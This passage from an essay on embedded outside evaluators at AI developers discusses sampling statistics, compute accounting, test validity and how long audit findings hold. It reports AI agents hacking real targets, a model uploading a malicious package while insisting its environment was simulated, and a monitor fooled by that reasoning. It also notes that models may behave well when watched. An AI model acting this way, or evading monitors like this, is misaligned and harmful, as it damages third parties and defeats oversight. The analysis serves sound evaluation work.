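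Speed may also matter less after the first year, since voluntary agreements have already shown legislators that an outside team can work inside a frontier developer. A short law could require every large developer to admit a team it had not chosen, while leaving devices, interviews and staffing to negotiation. It could also forbid the developer from ending that access before an agreed date without good cause. METR could then draft an unwelcome report knowing that the developer could not end its access in response.

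## What onsite presence cannot establish

Even if a law gave evaluators access to everything at a frontier developer, paid them from a public fund and stopped the developer from ending their work early, they could read only a small fraction of what the company's models do. They would also have to judge those models with tests whose designers don't fully trust them.

### What a clean sample proves

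Suppose six evaluators each read 100 randomly chosen transcripts a day for 60 working days and find no misbehaviour in any of the 36,000.

If a fraction *p* of all transcripts is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* transcripts contains no bad ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the evaluators find none, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. When *p* is small, the cut-off is very close to 3/*n* (the rule of three). For a sample of 36,000 transcripts, that is 1 in 12,000.

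After three months of reading transcripts and finding nothing, the evaluators could not rule out that 1 in 12,000 was bad. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts when it looked for further hacking incidents in 2026, and that rate would mean about 40,000 bad ones among them.

Even this bound is optimistic, because it holds only if readers recognise every bad transcript they see. At 100 transcripts a day, a reader has less than five minutes for each, while the runs in Anthropic's four hacking incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. If readers noticed only half of the bad transcripts, the bound would double to about 80,000.

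Reading transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed the incidents that Anthropic already knew about. They involved seven runs among the 481 million transcripts, so a random sample of 36,000 had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of including any of them.

Automated search improves the odds because software can scan every transcript. Anthropic first scanned all 481 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. If evaluators drew their 36,000 transcripts from the flagged ones and found nothing new, they could put an upper limit of about 770 on the undiscovered cases in that group. They would learn nothing about the other 472 million, which might include an agent that quietly weakened internal code without using the internet.

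The results of a search also depend on how often it misses its target. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results. Evaluators should therefore run searches both with and without the chain of thought.

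Evaluators can also plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how many the search finds. If it finds all 100, then by the rule of three it probably misses at most about 3% of cases like those. But the evaluators have to think of the examples, and the search may do much worse on misbehaviour that nobody has imagined.

The best reply is that evaluators inside a company can learn which agents have broad permissions and which tests run without safeguards, and read those transcripts first instead of reading at random. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A team that suspected this partner's tests would have had a far better chance of finding the intrusions by concentrating on them, although it might have had no reason to suspect them before the first incident.

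### Proving that something is absent

To show that a company has no undisclosed model, evaluators would need to know that they had looked everywhere one could be, and the company is usually their main source for where to look. This is harder than showing that such a model exists, which a single training log can prove.

Even the company may not know which records to search. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* dates the fourth incident to January 2026, but Anthropic's first search left out the relevant transcripts. An embedded evaluator who relied on the same selection of transcripts would also have missed the intrusion.

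Records held by someone else can help, because the developer cannot edit them or leave them out. A cloud provider, for example, knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and declares 68 million for training, research and customer traffic. The remaining 4 million could run 10,000 chips for more than two weeks. Idle or broken chips might explain the gap, but the evaluators would know to ask about it.

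The provider's records would give evaluators a total that did not come from the developer. They might not show what the chips were computing, so a developer could still pass off a training run as customer traffic. Providers may also be reluctant to embarrass a large customer, and a company such as Google, which runs its own data centres, would be supplying records about itself. To check that no provider was missing from the list, evaluators could look at the developer's payments. The developer would then have to hide a large secret contract from its accountants as well, unless a partner was paying for the computing.

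Outside records can also reveal what models did beyond the company's own systems, as with the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 of the agents' posts. Someone inside OpenAI could then have established when its staff first knew.

Developers could make such discoveries easier by giving a trusted third party the network addresses that their test systems use. Other organisations could then check their logs for visits from those addresses. This would not catch an agent that attacked from a hijacked computer. The list would also need protection from hackers.

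Evaluators rarely need to prove that nothing is hidden. If they can account for 95% of a developer's computing, a secret training run can have used at most the remaining 5%. That may be too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough to fine-tune an existing model into something more dangerous. A company set on deceiving its evaluators could also exploit any weakness in the accounting. Brundage and colleagues claim to rule out significant deception only at their highest assurance level, which they did not consider feasible in January 2026.

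### The limits of the tests

Deep access does not guarantee that evaluators will understand what they see. Anthropic had the models, the transcripts and the people who trained them, but its first interpretation of the models' actions was still wrong. In July 2026, it said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought Claude had been biased towards this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" based only on what Claude said it believed.

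Anthropic's later investigation used resampling, in which researchers restart a model partway through a transcript, change some of what it sees and watch whether it acts differently. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also analysed the model's internal activations and found only weak evidence that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

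Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. When it later built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Among newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

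These percentages are hard to interpret. In every harmful run, the model wrote that it thought the situation was at least partly fake, and it was right. The newer models might attack real companies in a third of such situations, or they might misbehave only when they correctly see that nobody will be hurt. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. METR would face the same uncertainty if it repeated the exercise onsite at Anthropic.

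Results can also vary greatly between situations that look similar. Anthropic had Opus 5 continue another model's work from just before the harmful steps in three of the real incidents, and recorded whether it went ahead. It held back every time in one incident, about half the time in another and almost never in the third. The test covered only the next step, but an evaluator who had tried only the first of these incidents might have called the model safe.

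Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results "actually tell us much outside of the specific settings" used. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that using many agents instead of a single model adds sources of variation to the result. This is a particular problem inside AI developers, where many agents may work together with broad permissions.

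An embedded team does have the important advantage of being able to study models doing real work. When an agent fixes a fault in the company's actual code, the evaluators need not wonder whether an unrealistic simulation revealed that it was being tested. Mallen also thinks evaluators already have valuable and fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

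Ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to cause a catastrophe, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of what the model would do with such a chance. Models may also behave well because they guess that someone is reading their logs. An embedded team may be most useful for finding out how well tests predict real behaviour. Before a model entered internal use, the team could record a forecast based on the tests, for example that the model would try to get around its permissions in one task out of 1,000. A month later, it could compare the forecast with the logs. After several models, evaluators would have some idea of how far to trust the tests, at least for kinds of misbehaviour that occur often enough to measure.

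### How long a finding lasts

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models between August and October. METR's separate assessment of the company's pace, published the same day, was more current and included high-level conclusions about risk.

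Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. METR (2025) had already accepted something similar in its review of Claude Opus 4, agreeing that the risk was also low for other models within a defined scope and that Opus 4.1 fell within that scope. By contrast, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers one version of a document that METR received on 3 March. Readers can tell from that date how old the evidence is, but not what change would make the conclusion unsafe to rely on.

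A condition is useful only if evaluators can check it quickly. For instance, a finding of low sabotage risk might hold only while the company monitors at least 95% of its agents' sessions and no internal model can complete tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. If a new model completed longer tasks, the finding would lapse even if nobody had yet shown that the model was dangerous.

A team continuously onsite might learn of a new model on the day staff began using it, while a remote auditor might have to wait for the company's next report. But learning of the model sooner does not make the analysis faster. METR spent about eleven weeks assessing Anthropic's pace. If a new model entered internal use every six weeks and a full assessment took twelve, two newer models would be in use by the time each assessment was ready.

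An embedded team could save time by not repeating everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. METR designed its four-company exercise to be repeated periodically, without waiting for public releases. The team could combine both approaches by running a standard set of tests on every new internal model and keeping its longest investigations for changes the tests could not explain.

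Telling the public that a finding has lapsed could reveal a secret. If METR withdrew a conclusion because a new model had passed the 40-hour limit, Anthropic's competitors would learn that such a model existed. METR could instead publish a monthly list that marked each conclusion as current or lapsed without giving reasons. Readers could still guess some reasons, but developers should accept that, because otherwise people might rely on a conclusion that the evaluators no longer believed.

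### When presence looks like approval

People may assume that a developer is safe because respected evaluators work there, whatever those evaluators have written. In 2023, many people mistook METR's informal pilots for audits. Companies also have an interest in drawing attention to their evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish called METR's November work "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea". Anthropic was then preparing to list its shares. His remark was fair, but some investors might remember only that METR had been let in, and not its finding that the company's public report had understated the acceleration.

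A report can prevent some of this confusion by stating its limits at the start. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) do this well in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR published their review five days after Anthropic announced METR's embedded team, so readers could easily have thought that it came from people with employee-level access. The reviewers state in the opening that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, did not have the access described in the announcement, and considered their review "relatively lightweight". They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but removed nothing, and that METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

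Reports can also make their conclusions harder to quote as general approval. In its 2025 review, METR graded Anthropic's claims one by one. It only "mostly" agreed, for example, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. OpenAI recommends that evaluators who test models describe the exact system, the claim under test and the budget, and explain how they checked for problems such as the model cheating or recognizing the test.

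Including numbers would also help. "We found no sabotage" sounds much more reassuring and is much easier to misunderstand than "We found no sabotage in 36,000 random transcripts, but up to 40,000 of the company's 481 million could still contain it." An access agreement could require the developer to use the longer version whenever it cites the finding in advertising or investor documents. Journalists would still shorten it, but the developer would have less excuse to do so.

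If evaluators stayed away to avoid giving false comfort, the public would have only the company's own assurances. So far, METR's access to Anthropic has often given the public a less comforting picture, which is some evidence that its work does more than reassure people. False comfort would be a more serious worry with an evaluator that never published anything its host disliked.

The developer's own staff can be falsely reassured as well. An engineer who knows METR examines the monitoring system may test it less, while METR may assume the engineer has already tested the basics. The NRC's confidence in the owner of Davis-Besse led it to send fewer inspectors while the reactor lid was corroding. Evaluators should therefore state which of the developer's checks they repeated and which they took on trust, and give that list to the engineers as well as the public.
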